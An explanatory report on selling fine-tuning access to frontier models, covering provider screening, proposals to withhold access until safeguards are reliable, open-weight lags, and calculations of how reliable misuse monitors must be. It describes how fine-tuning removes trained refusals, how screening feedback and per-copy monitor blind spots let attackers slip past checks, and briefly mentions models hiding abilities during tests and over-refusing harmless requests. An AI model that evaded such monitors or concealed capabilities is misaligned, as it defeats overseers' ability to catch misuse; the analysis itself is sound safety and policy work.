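# Fine-tuning access to frontier models with dangerous capabilities

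## How outside developers fine-tune a model they do not hold

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. A fine-tuning API (application programming interface) lets a customer fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads data, the provider trains a copy of its model on it, and the customer uses that copy over the internet. Several AI developers and the large cloud platforms have sold such services for models whose weights they keep secret.

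A biotechnology company with fifteen years of laboratory records might want a model that classifies write-ups of new experiments as its own scientists would. A general-purpose model does this poorly because it has never seen the company's categories or shorthand. Fine-tuning on a few hundred old records might fix that. Another customer of the same service might want a copy of the model that answers questions about dangerous pathogens that the original refuses to answer. The two customers look alike to the provider at first, because each opens an account and uploads a file of examples. The honest company's file may well contain the more alarming biology.

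The stakes depend on what the model could do if it stopped refusing. A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "harmful capabilities" in much the same sense and distinguishes two versions of a model that has them. The pre-mitigation model has no safeguards and refuses nothing. The post-mitigation model, which customers normally use, has been trained to refuse and has filters around it. Developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case they have no earlier pre-mitigation model to test and must build a "helpful-only" version on purpose. The second customer is in effect trying to buy the pre-mitigation model.

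### Learning from answers and learning from scores

Customers can get a long way without any training. In OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, the company notes that good prompts may be all a customer needs. It gives four reasons to fine-tune as well:

- A training set can hold more examples than fit into one request.
- Prompts become shorter, which lowers cost and delay.
- Sensitive data can go into the training and need not travel with every request.
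- A small, cheap model can learn to do one task well where a larger model would cost too much.

For the biotechnology company the first and third reasons probably weigh most.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example prompts with the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The company would pair each old write-up with the category its scientists chose. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 carefully written ones. Needing so few examples is convenient for a customer with one narrow task, but it also means that a harmful fine-tuning job can be small.

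Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another AI model that turns each response into a number. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the loop, the platform samples several responses to a prompt, runs the grader on each, and updates the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the guide's worked example, a model answers questions about a fictional firm's security policy. One grader checks whether the model chose the right label (yes, no, or needs review) and gives 1 or 0. Another scores the explanation between 0 and 1. The total is

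reward = 0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score

A response with the right label and a middling explanation (scored 0.5) earns 0.75, while the same explanation with a wrong label earns 0.25, and training shifts the model toward the first. The method suits tasks on which experts agree about what a good answer is. If the model never succeeds at a task, the grader has nothing to reward and training cannot get started. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells a version. The customer writes the grader as code or uses another model as the judge, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

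The choice of method affects how much a screener can learn from the dataset alone. A supervised dataset contains full examples of the behavior the customer wants. In a reinforcement job, the grader defines much of that behavior, and the dataset may look like a plain list of questions.

### From upload to revocation

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft still shows how a job runs and who makes each decision.

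Before accepting any data, the provider decides whom to admit. OpenAI required a verified organization for reinforcement fine-tuning. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that this meant someone on the account had to upload pictures of an ID and their face, and that its writer was approved immediately. This kind of check establishes who someone is but not why they want the model, which is the difference between the two customers in the example.

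The customer assembles and uploads the dataset and chooses the base model and training method. The provider then screens the file. OpenAI does this automatically when a job starts, not when the file arrives, and a file that has passed once can be used for later jobs without delay. Microsoft hosts OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Under its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4 generation, Microsoft scores the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, it fails the job and tells the customer which categories were at fault. Honest customers need that message to repair their datasets, but dishonest ones can also use it to learn about the screening.

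Training runs on the provider's machines with settings the customer chose. During a reinforcement fine-tuning job, the customer can pause training and test the partly trained model. OpenAI runs its normal safety screening on this snapshot before releasing it, so customers cannot avoid screening by pausing early.

In that final check, the provider examines the trained copy rather than the data. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished copy in 13 categories, including hate, threats, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a copy that fails too many test cases in any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the copy and judges the replies against thresholds that customers cannot change. It logs only whether the copy is deployable.

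None of OpenAI's 13 categories names biological weapons or cyberattacks. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts, and OpenAI's example is how to shoplift. Microsoft's four categories are even further from these subjects. A copy that had lost all its refusals would probably fail on the listed categories, but the published lists give little reason to expect either company's check to stop a copy that had lost only its refusals about pathogens. Both companies may run tests that they do not publish.

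A copy that passes gets an identifier, and the customer calls it the same way as the original. The provider runs every request, so it can filter and record the traffic. Microsoft screens prompts and outputs in real time for both base and fine-tuned models. It also looks for recurring signs of abuse and may select samples of suspicious traffic for review, first by AI models and then, where necessary, by employees. It exempts some approved customers from data storage and human review, though automated review may continue.

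A single platform can keep different records for different models. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, though some enterprise customers are temporarily exempt. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. These rules do not mention fine-tuned copies, but in another version of the same documentation AWS writes that its classifiers may also run on those.

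When a cloud platform sells another company's model, the model's developer can't see how customers use it. AWS copies the developer's software for running and training the model into accounts that only AWS staff operate. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer has no access to logs, prompts or outputs. The developer presumably knows most about what its model could do if misused, but it has to rely on others to monitor its use.

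Either side can end the arrangement. A Microsoft customer can delete its fine-tuned model at any time, and Microsoft can slow down or suspend an account where it has detected abuse. AWS can likewise suspend a customer who breaks its terms or fails to answer questions about them. Suspension does not recover text the fine-tuned model has already produced. If the second customer wants only a few dozen answers, suspending the account afterwards achieves little, and the provider has to rely on screening beforehand and on filters that act in real time.

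### What the provider can see and take back

Researchers commonly sort access to a model into three levels. The table describes each level from both the provider's and the user's side. For white-box access, it covers the simplest case, in which the user holds the weights.

| Level | What the user can do | What the provider can see | What the provider can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Inputs and outputs, as far as it keeps them | All further use |
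| Gray-box, as with a fine-tuning API | Also train a copy on data of the user's choice | The training data, the grader, the trained copy and its traffic | The copy and all further use |
| White-box, with the weights in hand | Run, inspect and retrain the model at will | Nothing after the handover | Nothing |

Researchers disagree on how to classify fine-tuning access. Bowen and colleagues class fine-tuning APIs as gray-box access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count the ability to fine-tune as white-box access and reserve "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. They rank access by how thoroughly it lets an outside evaluator test a model for dangerous capabilities. For questions of misuse, it is more useful to rank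 access by what the provider keeps, which puts a fine-tuning API in the middle. Charnock and colleagues also point out that an evaluator can use some white-box tools through an API without holding the weights, so the bottom row of the table does not fit every arrangement called white-box.

How much the middle row of the table differs in risk from the bottom one is disputed. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), argues that fine-tuning APIs bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk, because customers can undo the safeguards of either. This is right about the weights, but it puts less emphasis on the last two columns. A provider that reads the training data, tests the fine-tuned copy and filters its traffic has several chances to intervene, which the publisher of an open model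 gives up on release. The value of those chances depends on how well each check works.

### Refusals inside the model and filters outside it

Bowen and colleagues describe two ways a service can decline a request. The developer can train the model to refuse, or it can add a classifier, a separate model that flags harmful text and triggers a stock reply instead of an answer. Fine-tuning affects the two very differently, even though they may look the same to a user.

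Refusal training doesn't create a separate component that a provider could lock. The tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that hold the rest of what the model has learned, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights to match the customer's examples more closely or raise the grader's scores. If the examples reward compliance with harmful requests, the adjustment works against refusal, and ordinary training includes no term to preserve it. Many jobs are parameter-efficient, meaning they train only a small set of parameters. Google Cloud contrasts these with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. In principle, training fewer parameters offers little protection, because the model's behavior depends on all its parameters together and a small trained set can be enough to change it.

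A model trained to refuse certain requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. Stanford HAI drew this conclusion from a test in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many kinds of request that the examples had not covered. The training seemed to remove guardrails without teaching the model anything new, so the pre-mitigation model is the natural yardstick for the second customer's prospects. It may slightly underestimate them, because a customer's data can add knowledge that the original model lacked, and reinforcement learning can raise a success rate that was already above zero.

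A classifier has its own weights, which the customer's fine-tuning job does not change. The provider can use the same classifier with the original model and every fine-tuned copy, and can update it without retraining any of them. Even if a copy refuses nothing, the classifier can still filter its answers.

That independence has limits, because the classifier scores text and a retrained model may write in ways that the classifier's training did not cover. A strict threshold would also interrupt the biotechnology company's legitimate work many times a day, since its everyday traffic covers the subjects that a biology classifier exists to flag. The provider could exempt the company from the filter, but would then be relying on refusals trained into weights that the company can change through fine-tuning.

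## The argument for withholding access until safeguards are reliable

Because customers can train refusals away, a company that sells fine-tuning needs to know what its model would do without them. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues, writing for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed that a company whose model would be dangerous without safeguards should withhold fine-tuning until it has "highly reliable" ones. The proposal takes up one sentence of a paper whose broader aim is to persuade AI companies to report tests of their models both before and after adding safeguards. The two results would inform several decisions, including whether to offer fine-tuning.

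### Four combinations of capability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether the pre-mitigation model has dangerous capabilities and whether the post-mitigation model consistently refuses dangerous requests.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses consistently | Probably offer an API and also release the weights |
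| Not dangerous | Often complies | Possibly deploy the model, but strengthen safeguards before a more capable one arrives |
| Dangerous | Refuses consistently | Possibly offer a restricted API; give no white-box access; offer fine-tuning only behind highly reliable safeguards |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Deploy in no form until safeguards are stronger |

A model that is harmless without safeguards stays harmless if they fail. The paper does not discuss fine-tuning for such models, but a company that is allowed to publish a model's weights is presumably also allowed to sell fine-tuning.

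This argument concerns models that have dangerous capabilities but consistently refuse to use them. A restricted API may be acceptable for such a model if customers can only send prompts, because the company can fix weaknesses once it learns of them. White-box access is ruled out because the company can't fix weaknesses after handing over the weights. Fine-tuning access leaves the company's filters in place but lets customers change the model's refusals. Tests showing that the original model consistently refuses are therefore weak evidence that a copy trained on a customer's data will do the same.

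### What the rule assumes

The paper gives the argument in pieces. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Without safeguards, the model could materially help someone cause large-scale harm.
2. Tests of refusal in conversation cover only what users can get by prompting, and even there testers cannot find every way around the safeguards.
3. Training gives customers another way around refusals, and moderation of fine-tuning services does not reliably stop them.
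4. A customer of a fine-tuning service may therefore end up with something close to the pre-mitigation model.
5. Making that model available would do more harm than the fine-tuning service does good.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about moderation, which Bowen and colleagues support with four papers from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers got past the checks on such services. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) draws on one of the same papers to argue that the problem extends beyond open weights, though removing safeguards from open weights is far cheaper and nobody can reverse their release. These results show that particular services failed at a particular time, not that every service must fail, which is presumably why the rule would delay access rather than ban it.

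Bowen and colleagues never state the argument's last step, the comparison of harm with good. They assume that nobody should expose a dangerous pre-mitigation model. A company could reject this assumption with either of two arguments that have serious defenders: that the same capability is already available elsewhere, or that honest customers gain a great deal from fine-tuning.

The paper also does not put a number on "highly reliable." A company that stops nine harmful jobs in ten and one that stops 9,999 in 10,000 could each claim to meet the standard. Any figure would depend on how many people try and how much harm a single success could do.

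### A case study with four models

To show how the scheme works, Bowen and colleagues applied it to four then-current models that are now long out of date. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability indirectly, using about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a benchmark of chemistry knowledge that could be useful for weapons. The questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused them, so a model's score with mitigations in place is a lower bound on the knowledge of its pre-mitigation version.

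To test refusals, Bowen and colleagues needed requests that sounded dangerous. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in open-ended form and kept the 39 that Llama Guard, a Meta classifier, marked as unsafe. An automated evaluator then judged whether each model had complied. The verdicts depend on what score counts as dangerous, and they tried two limits.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests | Verdict if up to 60% accuracy is acceptable | Verdict if up to 80% is acceptable |
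|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Restricted API possible; prevent malicious fine-tuning | Deployment possible |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | No deployment until safeguards are stronger | Deployment possible; stronger safeguards needed for later models |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with open weights | Deployment possible |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with open weights | Deployment possible |

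At a limit of 60%, the rule about fine-tuning applies only to o1. At 80% it applies to none of the models, and under the scheme OpenAI could have published o1's weights. Bowen and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations and offer no evidence that a chemistry score of 60% or 80% corresponds to any particular amount of harm. The choice of limit also matters for real services. They report that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time without restrictions on the data, which was acceptable under either limit but would not have been under a limit of 40%.

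The refusal figures are also imprecise. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% means four to six answers. For a model that complied with five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 27%. GPT-4o clearly complied more often than the others, but a test of this size cannot distinguish a model that answers one dangerous request in fifteen from one that answers one in four. Refusal rates can also change after the test. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals on biology, retested four leading models weeks after the first test. Three models' scores had moved by 12 to 28 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed steady.

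The largest gap is that Bowen and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the four models, so the study contains no evidence on whether o1's safeguards would have survived fine-tuning. In an appendix, they did fine-tune five of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models to comply with harmful requests. Refusal rates on the 39 chemistry requests fell from 46–84% to 3–21%, while multiple-choice accuracy changed by no more than two points. Accuracy on the open-ended requests, a measure they trust less, showed no clear trend, falling in three models and rising in one. These results support the claim that fine-tuning removes refusals and leaves knowledge in place. They don't show whether a provider's checks would work, because people can fine-tune an open-weight model without going through a provider.

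### Objections to relying on the two tests

Some researchers think a developer needs only one sound safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On this view, testing can stop if the pre-mitigation model lacks dangerous capabilities or the post-mitigation model reliably refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that running the other test is still useful for planning. Refusal rates on a harmless model indicate whether the safeguards will be ready for a more dangerous successor, and capability tests on a well-guarded model indicate how bad a safeguard failure would be.

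That answer defends reporting both results. A more direct answer for fine-tuning is that a safety case holds only for the use it describes. A developer that has shown its model reliably refuses dangerous requests in conversation needs new evidence before it lets customers train the model. A developer that argues its model lacks dangerous capabilities is in a better position, because that argument covers most kinds of access, though a customer's data could still add knowledge that the tests did not find in the model.

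Capability tests can also understate what a model can do, since better prompts or tools might draw out more. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating scores as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. Leading models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a newer difficulty raised in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A safety margin is sensible, but its size can determine whether a model counts as dangerous. In the case study, a margin of ten points below the 60% limit would have classified Claude 3.5 Sonnet as dangerous and delayed fine-tuning access to it.

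Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, gave 13 such models 200 questions on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all of them scored at least 43%, while the median expert biologist scored below 33% on questions matched to their expertise. Reflection AI cautions that a high score does not show that a model can complete laboratory work or improve anyone's performance at the bench. A company that withheld fine-tuning access to every model that beat experts on such a test would withhold it for all 13, perhaps with little benefit.

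Bowen and colleagues also concede that their scheme, which addresses people who misuse a model, may reveal little about a model that is itself deceptive. They call for separate tests of alignment. This matters for fine-tuning mainly because a model that hid its abilities during testing would look harmless, and the company would see no reason to restrict training. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that building a helpful-only version for testing creates something worth stealing, but say strict security and limited access can contain that risk.

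### When comparable models are free to download

If an open-weight model matched a closed one on every dangerous task, a dishonest customer could download it, train away its refusals and run it where nobody monitors its use. Withholding fine-tuning access to the closed model would then prevent very little misuse, and honest customers would lose the service.

This is an argument from marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies pose. Developers of open-weight models use this argument to justify releasing weights, which is a bigger step than selling fine-tuning. Reflection AI rates its model Beam as "Limited" in four areas of severe risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, partly because Beam does not materially add to the threat from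 comparable open models. Beam came eighth of the 13 on the laboratory quiz.

Thinking Machines, which develops open-weight models and also sells fine-tuning, fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them, as OpenAI had done with an open-weight model of its own. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions remained comparable to existing open models on weapons-related and hacking tasks. This is better evidence about fine-tuning than Beam's quiz score, because Thinking Machines measured what a customer would have after the training. However, Inkling was not at the frontier, and Thinking Machines expects the balance to change as its models get closer.

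The argument for withholding access to frontier models depends on how far open models lag behind them. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the gap for hacking in July 2026. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and an average of four months for general capability in May.

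A lag of only months can mean a large difference in ability. That same July, the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of exploit about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so their comparison is close to the one that matters for fine-tuning, between what an attacker can download and what an attacker could reach if a provider's safeguards failed.

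These results suggest that withholding fine-tuning from a frontier model gives defenders more time, probably about half a year for hacking. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Half a year is enough to patch a lot of software, but it may help much less in biology, where countermeasures tend to take longer. AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI of a lag of a few months on both cyber and biology tasks. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks.

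A company could accept both the rule and the objection by offering fine-tuning only on models that open models have clearly matched. The date when fine-tuning becomes available would differ by subject, since open models might match a closed model on hacking while it still leads in virology. It would also depend on when other developers release their models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks changes little, but longer delays would keep a closed model's capabilities hard to get elsewhere for longer.

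An amateur cannot run Beam, with its 501 billion parameters, on a home computer, but companies also host open models, often cheaply. AISI estimates that a long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ease of use therefore does not necessarily make a hosted service more dangerous than a downloadable model. A fine-tuning customer also leaves behind an account, a dataset and a record of traffic, so someone planning a serious crime might well prefer an older model on private hardware. That weakens the case for withholding access somewhat further.

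The more serious weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release. If each of five releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, no single release looks significant, yet together they raise the risk by 28%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. Companies that justify their releases by pointing to one another can all be right that they add little risk while the total keeps growing. The evidence about marginal risk is also thin. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

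### The case for offering access

Withholding fine-tuning access also deprives honest users of its benefits. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) argues that cheaper fine-tuning makes misuse more likely on balance, but also describes what people gain from it. Independent researchers use fine-tuning to study how models work. One group used it to discover that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that its developer would never adapt for them. Wider access may also keep a few rich companies and states from being the only ones who can shape powerful models. The paper is about downloadable models, but the benefits for research and minority languages also apply to a hosted service. A hosted service would spread control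 only partly, because the provider can still refuse a customer or shut the service down.

Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning services, such as its own Tinker, give customers most of the benefits of openness, since they choose the data and the training method, while the provider keeps its oversight. It acknowledges that these services have more potential for misuse than a prompt-only API. As examples of the benefits, it cites the team that won a US government competition in automated cyber defense with a model fine-tuned to find and fix software flaws, and safety classifiers that OpenAI built by fine-tuning its own open-weight models. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the classifiers came from models whose weights were already public. The examples show that fine-tuning is useful to defenders, but not that defenders need to fine-tune the most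 dangerous closed models.

How much honest customers lose without fine-tuning access depends on whether they need a frontier model. The biotechnology company that wants its experiments sorted into categories could probably train a smaller or older model and lose little. A vaccine developer or a security firm may need the strongest model available, in the subjects that safeguards cover most heavily. Refusals already hinder these users. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused. When Reflection AI trained Beam, one stage of safety training improved refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and a later stage reversed much of both changes. Fine-tuning would let an honest specialist recover the lost help, but a dishonest customer would want the same change to the model.

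Removing the dangerous knowledge would avoid this conflict. Thinking Machines hopes that developers can leave some of it out of a model's original training data, particularly in biology, where much of it comes from specific documents. Fine-tuning would then uncover less, and the model might move into the "not dangerous" half of the scheme. Thinking Machines treats this as an open research question because a capable model might work out the missing knowledge.

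Providers can also choose their customers. The four-part scheme does not distinguish between an unknown customer and a known vaccine laboratory. Thinking Machines would offer fine-tuning to vetted defenders before offering it to the general public. *What AI companies should do*, a post from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, advises companies to deploy dangerous models so that users cannot reach the dangerous capabilities, and to deploy more narrowly where the risk of catastrophic misuse is substantial. It also recommends giving safety researchers deeper access, such as fine-tuning and helpful-only models. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators often get too little access and time to assess dangerous capabilities with confidence. They also argue that companies can probably manage the risks of greater access with technical measures and safeguards that other industries already use.

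The rule can work only if some outsiders get fine-tuning access before customers do. If a company let nobody outside train its model, it could never show outsiders that its safeguards survive training, so fine-tuning would either stay closed indefinitely or open on the company's word alone. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies test the security of their fine-tuning APIs and that government agencies get access to pre-mitigation models. Their rule makes most sense as a limit on general sale, with vetted testers given access earlier to find out whether the safeguards hold.

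## Calculating how reliable the safeguards must be

How reliable a safeguard must be depends partly on how many chances it gets to catch an attacker. A monitor that detects one harmful request in twenty may be good enough if an attacker needs a hundred answers and loses access the first time they are caught. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, made this argument in January 2024 in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. His post is mostly about models that customers can only prompt and has just one short paragraph on fine-tuning, but his calculation makes it fairly easy to see which of its assumptions fine-tuning would undermine.

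### A weak monitor with many chances

Greenblatt imagines a small group of amateurs who want to build a biological weapon and keep getting stuck. He assumes that a model would help them by giving the equivalent of many hours of expert advice over hundreds, possibly thousands, of queries. To prevent this, the provider leaves the relevant biology out of its main model's training data and sells a separate biology model to customers who have proved their identity, for example with a passport. Several AI monitors score each query and answer for signs of bioterrorism, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If the experts find evidence of an attempt, the provider bans the customer permanently and refers them to the FBI.

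The experts can't read much. Greenblatt supposes that they have time for 0.1% of queries, which means the monitors can afford a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags) of about 0.1%. On a service with a million honest queries a day, that would still give the experts around 1,000 harmless ones to read daily. At this setting, he supposes, the monitors flag any one harmful query from a competent attacker with a probability of only 5%. If an attack takes n queries and the provider catches each with probability p, then

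chance of catching the user before they finish = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the chance that every query slips through is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the provider catches the user in time with a probability of 99.4%. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The attacker needs many queries.
- The monitors have a fresh, independent chance at each query, however many they have already missed.
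- A human reads each flagged query and recognizes it for what it is before the attacker has finished.
- A ban holds, so the attacker cannot return under another name and carry on.

In a footnote, Greenblatt considers a model so good that 1 to 30 answers would be dangerous, for instance because it had excellent high-level ideas. He doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much but calls the question a possible crux. A commenter on the post argued that a few queries might well be enough once models surpass human experts in the relevant fields, and that such models would also attract better-resourced attackers, such as states.

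Companies still rely on the assumption. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defense, because it hypothesizes that someone seeking a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. This reasoning applies to novices working with known pathogens, and OpenAI is preparing a separate analysis for experts designing new ones.

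The assumption now holds less well for hacking. Greenblatt expected AI to matter mainly by making hackers' labor cheaper, and he guessed that a provider could keep damage below $100 million by letting through no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries, or $1,000 of damage per query. In OpenAI's tests, Astra needed little more than an initial prompt to build a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, and it adapted the attack to the browser's official release in another 12. If n counted only the user's prompts, it would be close to 1. A monitor can also examine each step the model takes, so the formula may still work if n counts steps, but the monitor would then have to recognize the attack from individual steps.

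The independence assumption is the most doubtful. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute had tested by late 2025. An attacker with one doesn't face an independent 5% risk on each query. Greenblatt proposes running several different monitors, some built on different base models and some seeing only part of the conversation, and banning people caught experimenting. OpenAI similarly trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

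Monitors may by now be much better than Greenblatt assumed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, half the false positive rate in his example. Red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the safeguards, made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. These figures don't directly give a value for p, because a single vulnerability might work a hundred times in a row.

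### How quickly the answer changes

Greenblatt works out only the case in the first row of this table. The other rows apply his formula to different inputs.

| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of catching each one | Chance of catching the user in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.4% |

When p is small, the attacker's chance of escaping detection depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of queries the monitors would flag if nobody stopped the user. The attacker is unlikely to escape if that number is 5, but has better than even odds if it is 0.5. If a more capable model gives the same help in a tenth of the queries, the monitors' chance of catching each query has to rise from 5% to about 40% to give the same protection.

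The number of attackers matters too. If 200 separate people each face a 99.4% chance of capture, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Greenblatt anticipates this objection and proposes that the provider close the biology service, or make its monitoring substantially more reliable, once there are more than three open FBI investigations into attempts to build weapons with its models. This rule works well on his assumptions, since if attackers come one at a time, the chance that one succeeds before the provider has caught four is only about 2%. Raising the chance of catching each query from 5% to about 9.5% would also help, cutting the chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds from about 70% to about 1%.

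### When the monitors cannot recognize the answers

Greenblatt writes that customer fine-tuning makes the situation "notably more complicated", because customers might train knowledge into the model that the monitors lack. A monitor has to understand an answer to judge whether it is dangerous. The biotechnology company's copy might discuss experiments in the company's own shorthand, and a monitor that wasn't trained on that shorthand could not distinguish a routine result from an alarming one. Fine-tuning also weakens the first measure in his scheme, because a customer could restore some of the biology knowledge that the provider had left out of the main model.

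This kind of failure breaks the independence assumption in a way that more queries can't repair. Suppose that the monitors are blind to a share b of harmful fine-tuned models and work as before on the rest. Then

chance of catching the user = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The part in square brackets can never exceed 1. If b is 30%, the provider's chance is 69.6% after 100 queries and 70% after 1,000, and further queries cannot raise it above 70%. The 30% is only an illustration, but any blind spot that applies to the whole copy limits the provider's chance in this way.

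A provider could easily overlook the problem if it measured only the average detection rate. In this example, the monitors catch 5% of harmful queries on seven copies in ten and none on the rest, for an average of 3.5%. If every query instead had an independent 3.5% chance of detection, the provider would catch 97% of attackers within 100 queries. The average is the same in both cases, so the provider has to measure detection on each copy to distinguish them.

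The stopping rule also fails. With a 30% blind spot, the chance that some attacker succeeds before the provider has caught four rises from about 2% to about 77%. Even the 77% figure assumes that attackers land in the blind spot by chance. Customers who learned what kind of training produces an unreadable copy could all choose it, and the provider would be falsely reassured by how few investigations it opened.

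Greenblatt suggests offering fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. Such contracts reduce the number of possible attackers and give the provider somebody to hold responsible. If they cut the number of attackers from 200 to five, and the monitors could read every copy, the chance that any attacker succeeded would fall from 70% to about 3%. With the 30% blind spot, the chance would still be 84%, so the contracts would have to keep out nearly every attacker. A large company can also employ a malicious person or lose a password, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

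Checking the fine-tuning job before the customer can use the copy would help if the check caught some copies that the monitors miss. An AI auditor in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding an auditor this good to the monitors in the example would raise the ceiling from 70% to about 87% if its misses were unrelated to theirs, but would not raise it at all if the auditor missed every copy that the monitors could not read.

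*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed that checking training or usage samples one at a time has a fundamental limit. A provider therefore has reason to examine many samples together, or to examine the trained copy. Some safeguards for prompting have already moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, and that its threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts.

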